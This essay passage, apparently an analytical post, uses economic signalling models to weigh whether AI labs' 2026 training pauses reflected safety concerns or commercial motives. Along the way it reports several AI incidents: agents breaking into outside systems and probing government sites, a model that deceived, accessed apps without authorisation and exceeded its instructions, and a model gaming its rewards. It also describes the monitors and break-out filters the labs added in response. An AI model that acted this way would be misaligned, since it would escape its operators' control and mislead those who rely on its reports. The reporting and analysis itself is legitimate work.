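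That would not make the refusal insincere, because its sincerity depends on what Anthropic expected in February, when the government was threatening it with a penalty that no American company had faced. Hegseth also tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which could have cost the company some of its largest customers. A judge in San Francisco later blocked that order and struck down one of the two designations, but an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. A company that cared only about money would have taken a considerable gamble by refusing.

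The dispute does make later sacrifices less convincing, because every lab has now seen that standing on principle can attract customers. Suppose the dispute doubled the value of being believed in the earlier example, from 6 to 12. Cynical labs would then gain from pauses of up to 12 weeks instead of 6, and sincere labs from pauses of up to 60. A pause longer than 12 weeks could still distinguish sincere labs from cynical ones, but a 10-week pause, which used to be enough, no longer would.

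The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will risk money for a principle, in this case one about how the military uses a finished product. But it is little evidence of whether the company thinks training its next model is dangerous. Spence made a similar point about education, which may be a good signal for some jobs and useless for others.

People who want Anthropic to pause have cited its dispute with the Pentagon as encouragement. In June, a LessWrong user argued that the company should stop improving its models for three months, and that this might not hurt its share listing because resisting the Pentagon had seemed to help it. Another user replied that it would have been fairly easy to predict that the dispute wouldn't hurt Anthropic's revenue, but much harder to say the same of a halt to all work on better models. The second user has the better argument, because Anthropic's customers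 could use the same Claude after the refusal as before it, but during a long pause they would be paying for an ageing model while competitors released new ones.

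## Whether expected gains from regulation could pay for an insincere pause

In one version of the moat reading, a cynical lab might accept losing customers during a long pause if it expected a favourable law to make up for the lost revenue. Legislators might ignore a lab that calls its work dangerous while carrying on, but listen to one that stops.

Economists have studied similar behaviour among polluting companies, which sometimes do more than the law requires and then ask for a stricter law.

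### Denicolò's model of overcompliance

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, imagines two companies that make the same product. Each can use a dirty process or a cleaner, more expensive one. The clean process adds θ to the first company's cost per unit and θ + c to the second's, so c is the first company's advantage. Both companies know whether θ is low or high, but the government does not. The government wants what is best for society, so it would make the clean process compulsory if it knew that θ was low, but not if it knew that θ was high. At the start, it thinks θ is likely enough to be high that it does not require the clean process.

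The first company then decides whether to adopt the clean process voluntarily. The government sees its choice, revises its estimate of θ and decides whether to require the process in the next period. The second company only loses from such a rule, so it uses the dirty process for as long as it can.

The first company profits from the rule whether θ is low or high, because the rule hurts its competitor more. The government therefore has no reason to believe the company if it merely announces that the clean process is cheap. Early adoption is more convincing because it costs more when θ is high.

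In one numerical example, θ is either 0 or 1/8 of the highest price that any buyer would pay, and c is 1/4 of that price. If each company's ordinary profit is 100, the model's formulas give these profits for the first company:

| | Clean process is cheap (θ = 0) | Clean process is expensive (θ = 1/8) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rule, both dirty | 100 | 100 |
| First company adopts the clean process alone | 100 | 56 |
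| Rule makes both companies adopt it | 156 | 127 |

When the process is expensive, the company gives up 44 in the first period to gain 27 in the second. The bluff is profitable only if the second period counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the first, for example because it lasts longer.

The model has three possible outcomes, depending on how much the future matters. If it matters little, the company never adopts the clean process early and the government learns nothing. If it matters somewhat more, the company adopts early only when θ is low, and the government correctly concludes that a rule would be worthwhile. If it matters a great deal, a company with a high θ sometimes bluffs, and the government responds by regulating only some of the time. (A second equilibrium is possible in that case, in which nobody adopts early, but Denicolò finds it less reasonable.)

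Suppose the government initially puts the chance of a low θ at 20% and would regulate if it were above 50%. Out of 100 such companies, 20 have a low θ, and all of them adopt early. If a quarter of the other 80 bluff by adopting early too, only half of the 40 early adopters have a low θ, so the government is undecided about whether to regulate. Sometimes it then imposes a rule that does more harm than good, which is roughly what critics of the AI labs fear.

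No company in this model cares about pollution. When bluffing is unprofitable, the company adopts the clean process only for profit, and the government still learns the truth. So a lab could pause for commercial reasons and still give legislators accurate information.

Denicolò's main real-world example is the oil company Arco. In 1992 California adopted new gasoline standards that the industry's trade association strongly opposed. Arco, the largest firm, supported them. It had already developed a cleaner gasoline and asked the state to base the standards on that product. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, which suggests Arco may have gained from its competitors' higher costs.

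A safety pause fits this model imperfectly. Arco showed that the rule was cheap to obey, while a pausing lab mainly wants to show that the danger is great. In Denicolò's model, the government already knows how much harm the pollution does. Some of Anthropic's other measures fit better. In the November essay, Amodei called the company's voluntary actions first steps towards the law he proposed. That law would require embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic already works with such evaluators, so it can show that the requirement is practical, but it could have shown this without delaying any training.

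When the model has two established competitors, the first company gains from the rule only if c is greater than θ, meaning that the rule costs its competitor more than twice as much per unit. Anthropic may well find audits cheaper than its competitors do, but it's hard to see why a compulsory delay in training would cost OpenAI more than twice as much as it costs Anthropic. Denicolò calls the conditions for this kind of signalling "restrictive" and offers it in addition to other explanations of why companies do more than the law requires.

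### Restraint that invites a law, or prevents one

Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, reaches a similar result without assuming that the government learns anything. In the model, two identical companies choose whether to pay for clean technology, then lobby a government that is setting a tax on emissions. One company may pay for technology that would not be worthwhile without the lobbying, because it expects to win a high tax that will take customers from its competitor.

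Grey's main example is DuPont, the largest producer of the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. After decades of lobbying against restrictions, the company announced in March 1988 that it wanted a worldwide phase-out. It had already invested in substitutes, and one of its directors spoke of "tremendous market potential". A lab that pauses has no such substitute to sell. The nearest equivalent is its current model, which would stay competitive for longer if a law slowed every lab down. That would mainly help the lab with the best model when the law took effect.

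A company that shows what it can do may also face a tougher rule itself. In Puller (2006), *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the regulator cannot commit to a standard, so it revises the standard after seeing what companies have developed. A company can therefore hurt its competitors by innovating. Whirlpool, for instance, developed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter standards. But the regulator may raise the standard enough to take back some of the innovator's gain, and competitors may copy the innovation. Anthropic says it wants competitors to copy its safety practices. If they did, Anthropic would get less of an advantage from a law requiring those practices.

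Other economists assume that companies restrain themselves to avoid a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), identical companies cut pollution just enough that consumers don't think it worth organising to demand more. The paper notes that US emissions of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required this. In *A Rent-Seeking Model of Voluntary Overcompliance*, a single polluter makes a small concession so that an environmental group will lobby less hard. *A signaling motive for self regulation in the shadow of coercion* (2005) reverses Denicolò's assumption about who acts first. In its model, companies that would find a rule expensive restrain themselves early so that the government will treat them leniently later.

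Some experimental evidence supports this second group of models. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, activists and government officials reacted to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. If people react to AI pauses in the same way, a lab that wants a law to burden its competitors would be foolish to pause. David Sacks reacted this way in September, when he replied to the labs that they should go ahead and slow down on their own.

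A lab that feared a severe law could still pause to prevent it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that calls for new restrictions are growing and that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift. But such a lab would probably present its pause as proof that the industry could manage without a law. Amodei instead argued that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

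### From six weeks to sixteen

In the earlier example, each week of a pause costs a cynical lab 1 and being believed is worth 6, so it gains only from pauses shorter than six weeks. Suppose that a pause also raises the chance of a favourable law by 20 percentage points, and that the law would be worth 50 to the lab, or almost a year of halted training. The expected regulatory rent is then 0.2 × 50 = 10. After a pause of n weeks, the lab's gain is

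cynical lab: 6 + 10 − n

The limit rises to 16 weeks, so a 10-week pause no longer shows that a lab is sincere. Each extra percentage point adds half a week to the limit.

A longer pause could still separate the two kinds of lab. A sincere lab that expected the same rent would gain from pauses of up to 80 weeks, because its net cost is only 0.2 a week. But Patell and Guest point out that costly signals fail when the insincere side has more to gain from being believed. If the sincere lab asked for a law that gave it no rent, its limit would stay at 30 weeks, leaving aside any value it placed on the law's safety benefits. A cynical lab that expected a rent of more than 24 would then be willing to pause for longer, and no length of pause would distinguish the two.

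A rent of 10 is probably too high, though, because it assumes that the lab keeps the whole benefit, that the law costs it nothing and that it has no cheaper way to get the law passed. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different limits:

| Change to the example | Expected rent | Cynical lab's limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 weeks |
| The lab keeps only a quarter of the law's value | 2.5 | 8.5 weeks |
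| The pause uses up a 13-week lead, and the law's value with it | 10, falling to 0 | about 9 weeks |
| The law also costs the lab 30 | 4 | 10 weeks |
| Lobbying alone would achieve half of the 20 points | 5 | 11 weeks |
| The pause makes the law 5 points less likely | −2.5 | 3.5 weeks |

### Competitors share the benefit

A law that protects established labs protects all of them, including those that didn't pause. If four labs shared the rent equally, each would get 2.5, but only the lab that paused would bear the cost of the pause. Each lab would therefore prefer to let another do the pausing. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, describe the same problem when companies restrain themselves to prevent a law. They call preventing the law a public good for the whole industry.

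OpenAI would be well placed to share the gains from regulation. Lotz reports that on the day of Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligent systems could become. OpenAI had also given something up, since it delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its models got around security controls.

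Labs could avoid this problem by pausing together, and they would lose less ground to each other. If a joint pause halved the weekly cost to 0.5, a cynical lab that kept a quarter of the rent would gain from pauses of up to 17 weeks, longer than if it had paused alone and kept all the rent. Maxwell and colleagues similarly find that companies can head off regulation in more circumstances when they act together. A joint pause would probably slow AI more than a pause by one lab, but it would be weaker evidence that any of the labs was sincere.

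### The pause may use up the lead

A law that slowed every lab would help the leader most, but a lab that paused before the law took effect might lose its lead. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that a day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

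The 9-week figure in the table assumes that the law's value falls steadily to zero as the pause uses up a three-month lead. With a one-year lead, the limit would be about 13 weeks. A lab that is far ahead can therefore afford a longer insincere pause, so the same pause is more suspicious coming from it than from a lab in a close race.

Delay in passing the law has a similar effect. New York's governor took about six months to sign the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it, and Amodei's federal proposal is only an early outline. If a lab waited two years for the law and valued money 20% less for each year of waiting, its limit would fall from 16 weeks to about 12. It would fall further if the lab doubted that it would still be ahead by then.

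One commenter on StanislavKrym's post was suspicious because the new Congress takes its seats about six weeks after the announcement. Anthropic may well have wanted new legislators to notice. But attention in January would be worth much more to a cynical lab if a bill that suited it already had nearly enough votes to pass.

### The law may hit the pausing lab hardest

In *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Maxwell describes a reason for companies to hide how easily they could comply with a rule. A company that takes substantial voluntary steps reveals that its compliance costs are low, and regulators may then enforce the rule against it more strictly. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day waiting period carries this risk, because if it goes well, regulators could make 14 days a legal minimum and later lengthen it.

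Anthropic may also have more to lose than most labs from a speed limit on AI research, because a lab that gets more help from its models loses more when it has to stop using them. Constantin reports that, a few weeks before the delay, the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

Kennard argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy* that climate rules shift market share towards the companies that can adapt most cheaply, and that this is why some companies support rules that raise their own costs. By that reasoning, a purely commercial Anthropic should press hardest for evaluators and audits and leave out limits on the pace of development. Amodei's outline includes both, which counts against the idea that he wants a law only to gain an advantage, though a company can propose a strict limit and later accept a much weaker one.

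### Lobbying costs less

A cynical lab that wants a law can also lobby for it while continuing to train models. Suppose, as in the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, that a new model raises Anthropic's revenue by a tenth. At April's annualized revenue of $30 billion, releasing that model six weeks late would cost about $350 million, roughly 17 times the $20 million Anthropic gave to the political group Public First Action. Grey reports that American energy and fossil-fuel companies spent $540 million on lobbying during the 2013–14 Congress, which would cover just over nine weeks of such a delay.

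California and New York also both adopted AI safety laws that Anthropic supported in 2025, before it had announced any halt in training. A cynical lab would therefore consider how much a pause would add to what lobbying could achieve alone. If lobbying alone would raise the chance of the law by 10 points and a pause would add another 10, the expected rent from the pause is 5, not 10.

Lobbying and pausing could also strengthen each other, as lobbying and clean technology do in Grey's model. Legislators who have heard many companies warn about AI while continuing to build it might take a lobbyist more seriously if the lobbyist's company had paused. A cynical lab would probably get a better return from a short pause with heavy lobbying than from a long pause, because most of the political attention comes at the start.

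Legislators can also limit the reward. As in Denicolò's model, the more profitable it is to bluff, the less a sensible government should respond to a pause, and a weaker response reduces the 20 points. This protection depends on legislators realising that a pause might be insincere, so the cynics may help by pointing that out.

### When an insincere pause would pay

The moat reading is most plausible when a lab with a secure lead pauses briefly and a law that will spare it is close to passing. A small change in the votes could then be worth a great deal, and the lab would not have to wait long for its reward. The reading is much less plausible when a lab pauses for several months in a close race, and the law is only an outline and would slow that lab as much as its competitors. Bluffing would probably lose the lab money in that case, so even a lab that cared only about profit would have little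 reason to do it.

The hope of a new law is a poor explanation for Anthropic's November delay. The delay is short, but the company's lead is narrow, no bill based on Amodei's outline was close to passing, and the limits he proposed would bind Anthropic too. In the original example, however, trust from customers, recruits and officials is enough to make up for a pause of almost six weeks, so a cynical lab would hardly have needed the law as a reason to pause.

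## A pause as cover for a stalled or failed model

A lab whose new model has already failed can stop work on it, call the delay a safety pause, and avoid telling investors that the model disappointed. Such a lab loses little even from a fairly long pause, so this motive is harder to rule out than hype or a desire for a regulatory moat.

In the units used earlier, each week of a pause costs a healthy cynical lab 1, and being believed is worth 6. Suppose that a stalled lab loses only 0.3 a week. After a pause of n weeks, its gain is

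stalled lab: 6 − 0.3n

The stalled lab gains from any pause shorter than 20 weeks. A sincere lab, with a net cost of 0.2 a week, gains from pauses of up to 30 weeks. So only a pause of between 20 and 30 weeks would distinguish the two. If the stalled lab's cost fell to 0.2, no pause of any length would distinguish them.

These figures assume that the fault persists. If engineers could repair it in eight weeks, the lab would lose almost nothing during the repair and 1 per week afterwards, so its limit would be 14 weeks.

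A lab can also lose little by stopping training when chips are short. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that no company leaves its AI chips unused, so it has to decide what to use them for. He cites Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said the company's cloud business would have grown more than 40% if it had given all its newest chips to cloud customers. Microsoft had kept some for its own products and research. A lab that is short of chips faces the same choice, and when it stops training, it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

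A false excuse is risky, though, because the lab's researchers know how the training went. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that one of them exposes the lie, in which case the lab loses 6 instead of gaining 6. The expected reward falls from 6 to 3 (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6), and the stalled lab's limit falls from 20 weeks to 10.

How suspicious outsiders should be also depends on how often models fail. Suppose 20 of 100 labs are sincere, and half of those pause for 15 weeks whatever the state of their models. Every cynical lab with a stalled model would copy them, but no other cynical lab would. If a tenth of the 80 cynical labs have stalled models, 10 sincere labs and 8 cynical ones pause, so a pausing lab has a 56% chance of being sincere. If a quarter have stalled models, the chance is only 33%.

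### The disappointing models of 2024 and 2025

The suspicion had some basis in recent history. In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported the same month that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own lab, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

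OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and stopped offering it to developers that July. In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the largest of its Llama 4 models, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. GPT-5 came out in August and disappointed many users who had expected an improvement as large as the one to GPT-4.

These reports described real trouble with particular models, but they were poor evidence that AI in general was about to stop improving. The labs got large gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. Claude Mythos Preview then did better than earlier models on the British government's hacking tests. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6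 Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had deployed broadly. Shrinking returns across the industry are therefore a weak explanation for a pause in 2026, although any single training run can still go wrong.

The companies behind the disappointing models of 2024 and 2025 also didn't use safety as an excuse. OpenAI gave Orion a more modest name than GPT-5, and Anthropic moved on to Claude 4 without ever releasing 3.5 Opus. A lab rarely has to explain a failed training run, because outsiders seldom know when one began or what the lab hoped for. It needs a cover story mainly when it has promised a product or the failure has leaked.

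### What would tell a stalled model from a dangerous one

Four observations would help to separate the explanations, though each can mislead.

| Observation | More likely if the model has failed | More likely if safety is the reason | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before the pause | Little improvement on the previous model | Clear improvement, or a new dangerous skill | A model can do well on tests and still disappoint customers |
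| Use of the freed chips | Restarting the same training run | Safety tests and security work | A sincere lab may also use most of them to serve customers |
| Rivals' progress | Rivals have stalled too, so waiting costs little | Rivals are advancing, so waiting is expensive | One lab's training run can fail while others succeed |
| Strength of the next model | Weak, or built from scratch | Strong, soon released and built on the paused model | The lab may have repaired a fault during the pause |

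Independent tests from before the pause are the best evidence, because the lab can't improve the results afterwards. But these tests are rare, since labs usually let outsiders test a model only shortly before its release, and a lab that halts pretraining may have no finished model to test.

Anthropic's November delay is unusual because the company postponed a training run that had not started, so that run could not have failed. A sceptic would have to argue that an earlier run had gone badly, that Anthropic was short of chips, or that its schedule already had a gap.

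### OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025

In July 2025, Sam Altman indefinitely postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, about a week before its planned release. Anyone would have been able to download the model's weights. Altman said the team needed more time for safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the work, called the model "phenomenal" but said OpenAI could not withdraw it once people had copies.

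Other explanations for the delay involved competition. Samaa TV noted that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, on the same day. It reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, took the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models, though he put its closed models months ahead. If OpenAI's open model looked weak beside Kimi K2, the company had a reason to keep improving it.

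Analytics Insight offered a third explanation, citing unnamed sources who said the team was adding a recent research breakthrough to the model. This may repeat what Altman said in June, when he first postponed the model and said his researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". The June delay weakens the case that the later pause was cover for a stalled or failed model, because OpenAI was willing to give a technical reason when it had one.

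Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of the company's paid models, on reasoning problems. The delay lasted less than four weeks, enough time for safety tests and some further tuning but hardly enough to rebuild a failed model.

OpenAI also published a study in which it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, the model performed worse than o3, which the company already sold. Altman had said this kind of work needed more time. Kimi K2 may have added some pressure to polish the model, but safety is the better-supported explanation for the delay.

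### Did Anthropic have enough chips for Mythos?

The claim that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a computing shortage is stronger than the claim that OpenAI's delay was competitive, because Anthropic was short of computing power. When the company limited the model to selected organisations in April 2026, Thompson wrote that it was already struggling to serve its existing models, and that users were complaining it had made Claude worse. Customers on fixed-price subscriptions would have made the shortage much worse with unlimited access to Mythos. Amodei later said that Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a rate that would multiply it about 80-fold in a year. The company had planned for computing power to grow tenfold.

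Thompson suggested that keeping Mythos from the public also helped Anthropic commercially, because it made distillation harder and could let the company charge more for its models. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

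In May the columnist Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the suspicion was growing as Anthropic's service became less reliable. Anthropic replied that it had restricted Mythos purely for safety. Thompson did not think the danger was invented. He supported letting defenders use Mythos first and said that if this model was not a major threat, a later one would be.

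Anthropic put the same underlying model on general sale in June as Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark Anthropic reported. Thompson, who had some sympathy with the cynics, wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Fable 5 made other leading models "feel small and dumb". Anthropic was therefore not hiding a failed model, though it may have had other reasons to wait.

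Evidence about the shortage is more mixed. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it was more confident in its safeguards. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a rival theory that large new computing deals made the release possible. The June price cut fits this theory, because a company still very short of chips would have had little reason to make its best model so much cheaper.

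But a chip shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Fable 5 by subject, with filters that pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. A company that only lacked chips could have kept the high price, limited each customer's usage and left the model out of its subscriptions. The filters probably save some computing power, but they would be a strange way to ration it. Anthropic had also promised its partners generous usage credits in April, when chips were scarcest.

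Anthropic most likely had both reasons. The model's danger explains why security organisations got it first and why the filters remained, while a shortage may explain part of the nine-week wait. Even if Anthropic acted only for safety, the hold is weaker evidence of its sincerity because the shortage would have kept it from serving many more customers anyway.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, a week after pausing training of its most advanced models, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but it also did things nobody had authorised. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It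 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain also said it showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

A sceptic could say that the model was not good enough. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and a small improvement on it would have looked embarrassing. OpenAI could also wait, because it already had a new flagship and had released smaller GPT-6 models the week before. Without published tests, outsiders can't measure how capable GPT-6.1 Astra was. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, but expectations before a launch are weak evidence.

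Two facts favour the safety explanation. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the company did not come forward to seek credit for its restraint. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a newsletter summary of the Journal's report, adds that OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for research. A base model is the product of pretraining, and OpenAI would have had less reason to keep it if pretraining had failed, so the trouble probably arose in later training.

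Waiting was also fairly risky for OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the week OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the hold. OpenAI said it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and cost less than a third as much to run. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that it also gained 9 percentage points on a science test and cost developers 20% less per token. These results show that OpenAI could still improve its models, but they reveal little about GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company had seven weeks to fix what was wrong.

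Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing and gave confusing answers, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. OpenAI thought some testers had missed last-minute improvements, but it acknowledged that users' experience could still be better. The company is evidently willing to release a flagship model with ordinary flaws, which makes it more likely that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for something more serious.

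The same fault could have made GPT-6.1 Astra both unsafe and a bad product. A business can't rely on a model that lies about its work or opens applications without permission, and that behavior becomes more dangerous as the model gets better at acting alone. If later training had rewarded the model for appearing to finish tasks, the deception would be both a technical failure and a safety failure, with the same cause. OpenAI would then have had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if it didn't care about safety. The hold is therefore good evidence that the fault was real, but much weaker evidence of how much profit the company would give up for safety.

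The opposite case, a strong model that customers would buy but that could help attackers, would reveal more about a lab's motives. OpenAI faced a similar case in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The model turned out to have those abilities, and OpenAI strengthened its protections and released it less than four weeks after the warning.

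### OpenAI's postponed share listing

A pause can also be read as cover for a delay in raising money. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list shares. On this reading, OpenAI's support for slowing down made it easier to postpone its listing. Training large models is extremely expensive, and a company that has to wait for investors' money would benefit if its competitors also spent less. Calling for an industry slowdown would also sound better than admitting that it was not ready to sell shares.

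This account fits some of the facts, but so does the simpler explanation that the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents made the company both more worried about safety and less ready to face public investors. In that case, neither reaction would be an excuse for the other.

Anthropic called for slowing down in September and still listed its shares in November, so a company can support slowing down even if it has not postponed a listing. Critics suspected Anthropic of using its warnings to promote a listing, and OpenAI of using its warnings to excuse not having one. If critics can fit the same statements to opposite financial plans, a company's plans are weak evidence of its motives.

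The date when OpenAI decided to postpone its listing would be more informative. If its managers made that decision for financial reasons before the summer's incidents, and only afterwards began to support a slowdown, the suspicion would be fairly strong. There would also be more reason for suspicion if OpenAI lost interest in slowing down as soon as it had raised the money. Neither finding would explain the training pauses of August and September, though, because those followed specific incidents.

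## How long and how broad the training pauses of 2026 were

OpenAI and Anthropic announced four training pauses between August and November 2026. Three followed incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. The fourth, Anthropic's delay of pretraining in November, did not follow such an incident. The companies kept selling their existing models during all four pauses.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
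|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 18 | August 31 | About September 25 | November 30 |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Training of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Length | Two weeks | Several weeks | No fixed length | At least six weeks |
| Stated reason | A break-in by its agents | Time to add monitoring and secure its test systems | Time to add safeguards | Better security and alignment |
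| Restart | After the two weeks | Mostly by August 31 | When OpenAI is confident in its safeguards | January, or later if progress is poor |

### The three pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in Time on August 18 that OpenAI had paused "frontier training efforts" and moved resources to safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). That sounds broader than the two-week stop to reinforcement learning that Axios described. Nolan reported that OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that alerts its safety and security staff to worrying behaviour and stops the model if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes.

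Anthropic disclosed its first pause thirteen days later. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company shut off the higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a filter to catch models trying to break out. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had restarted, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or a better filter was ready. Since Anthropic listed the pause among changes it had made over the past month, "several weeks" probably means four at most.

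Most of this pause was over before the public heard about it, which counts against publicity as the motive. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic spoke up only after OpenAI had won some credit for doing the same thing, and that customers had little reason to worry about a pause that had nearly ended.

In the same post, Anthropic described some slowdowns from earlier in the year. In February it threw away three days of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model had started gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The April freeze applied to changes in the environments, so it was not strictly a training pause.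 But Anthropic began the freeze before the summer's incidents and without announcing it, so it can't have been meant as advertising. The freeze did have commercial value, because faulty environments produce worse models.

OpenAI announced its second pause around September 25, after further unauthorised behaviour by its models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. The timing is consistent with either an attempt to change the next day's headlines or a quick response by a company that had just become alarmed.

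This was probably the broadest of the four pauses, since it covered training of OpenAI's latest models, not just one stage or some of the environments. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than eight weeks later, so at least some training had probably restarted well before then.

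People who wanted the labs to slow down mostly welcomed the August pauses. Roon, a popular commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success for the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that they were a good first step, but he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

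Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) argues that the break-ins were good PR because they showed how powerful the models were, and that calling for a coordinated slowdown let the companies look responsible while doing little. But it grants that pausing training or testing, even temporarily, is a good place to start.

### What Anthropic did in November

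Anthropic's November delay was part of a larger set of measures. In the paragraph StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, according to Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Constantin says this delayed some launches. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

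The staff changes may matter more than the delay, because a training run can restart in January while these researchers may still be doing other work. In the months before Amodei published his essay, Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). When the essay came out, the company was moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people who build its models. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post listed these transfers among several sacrifices that readers would miss if they looked only at the six-week delay.

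Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, and six weeks would indeed use up almost half of a three-month lead. But the same commenter said that OpenAI had also slowed down by about as much in the autumn because of its safety problems. If so, the delay returned Anthropic to roughly its earlier position against its closest competitor, and Anthropic lost ground only to companies that had not paused, such as Google.

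Amodei's figure also measures the delay to one training run, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models will be six weeks behind where they would otherwise have been.

### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project's estimate is only two to three days because Anthropic did not stop its research. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks testing new training methods with help from their existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn.

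Anthropic mainly loses the help that the delayed model would have given its researchers. If that model would have made research 6% faster than current models do (an invented figure), a six-week delay would lose Anthropic 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days.

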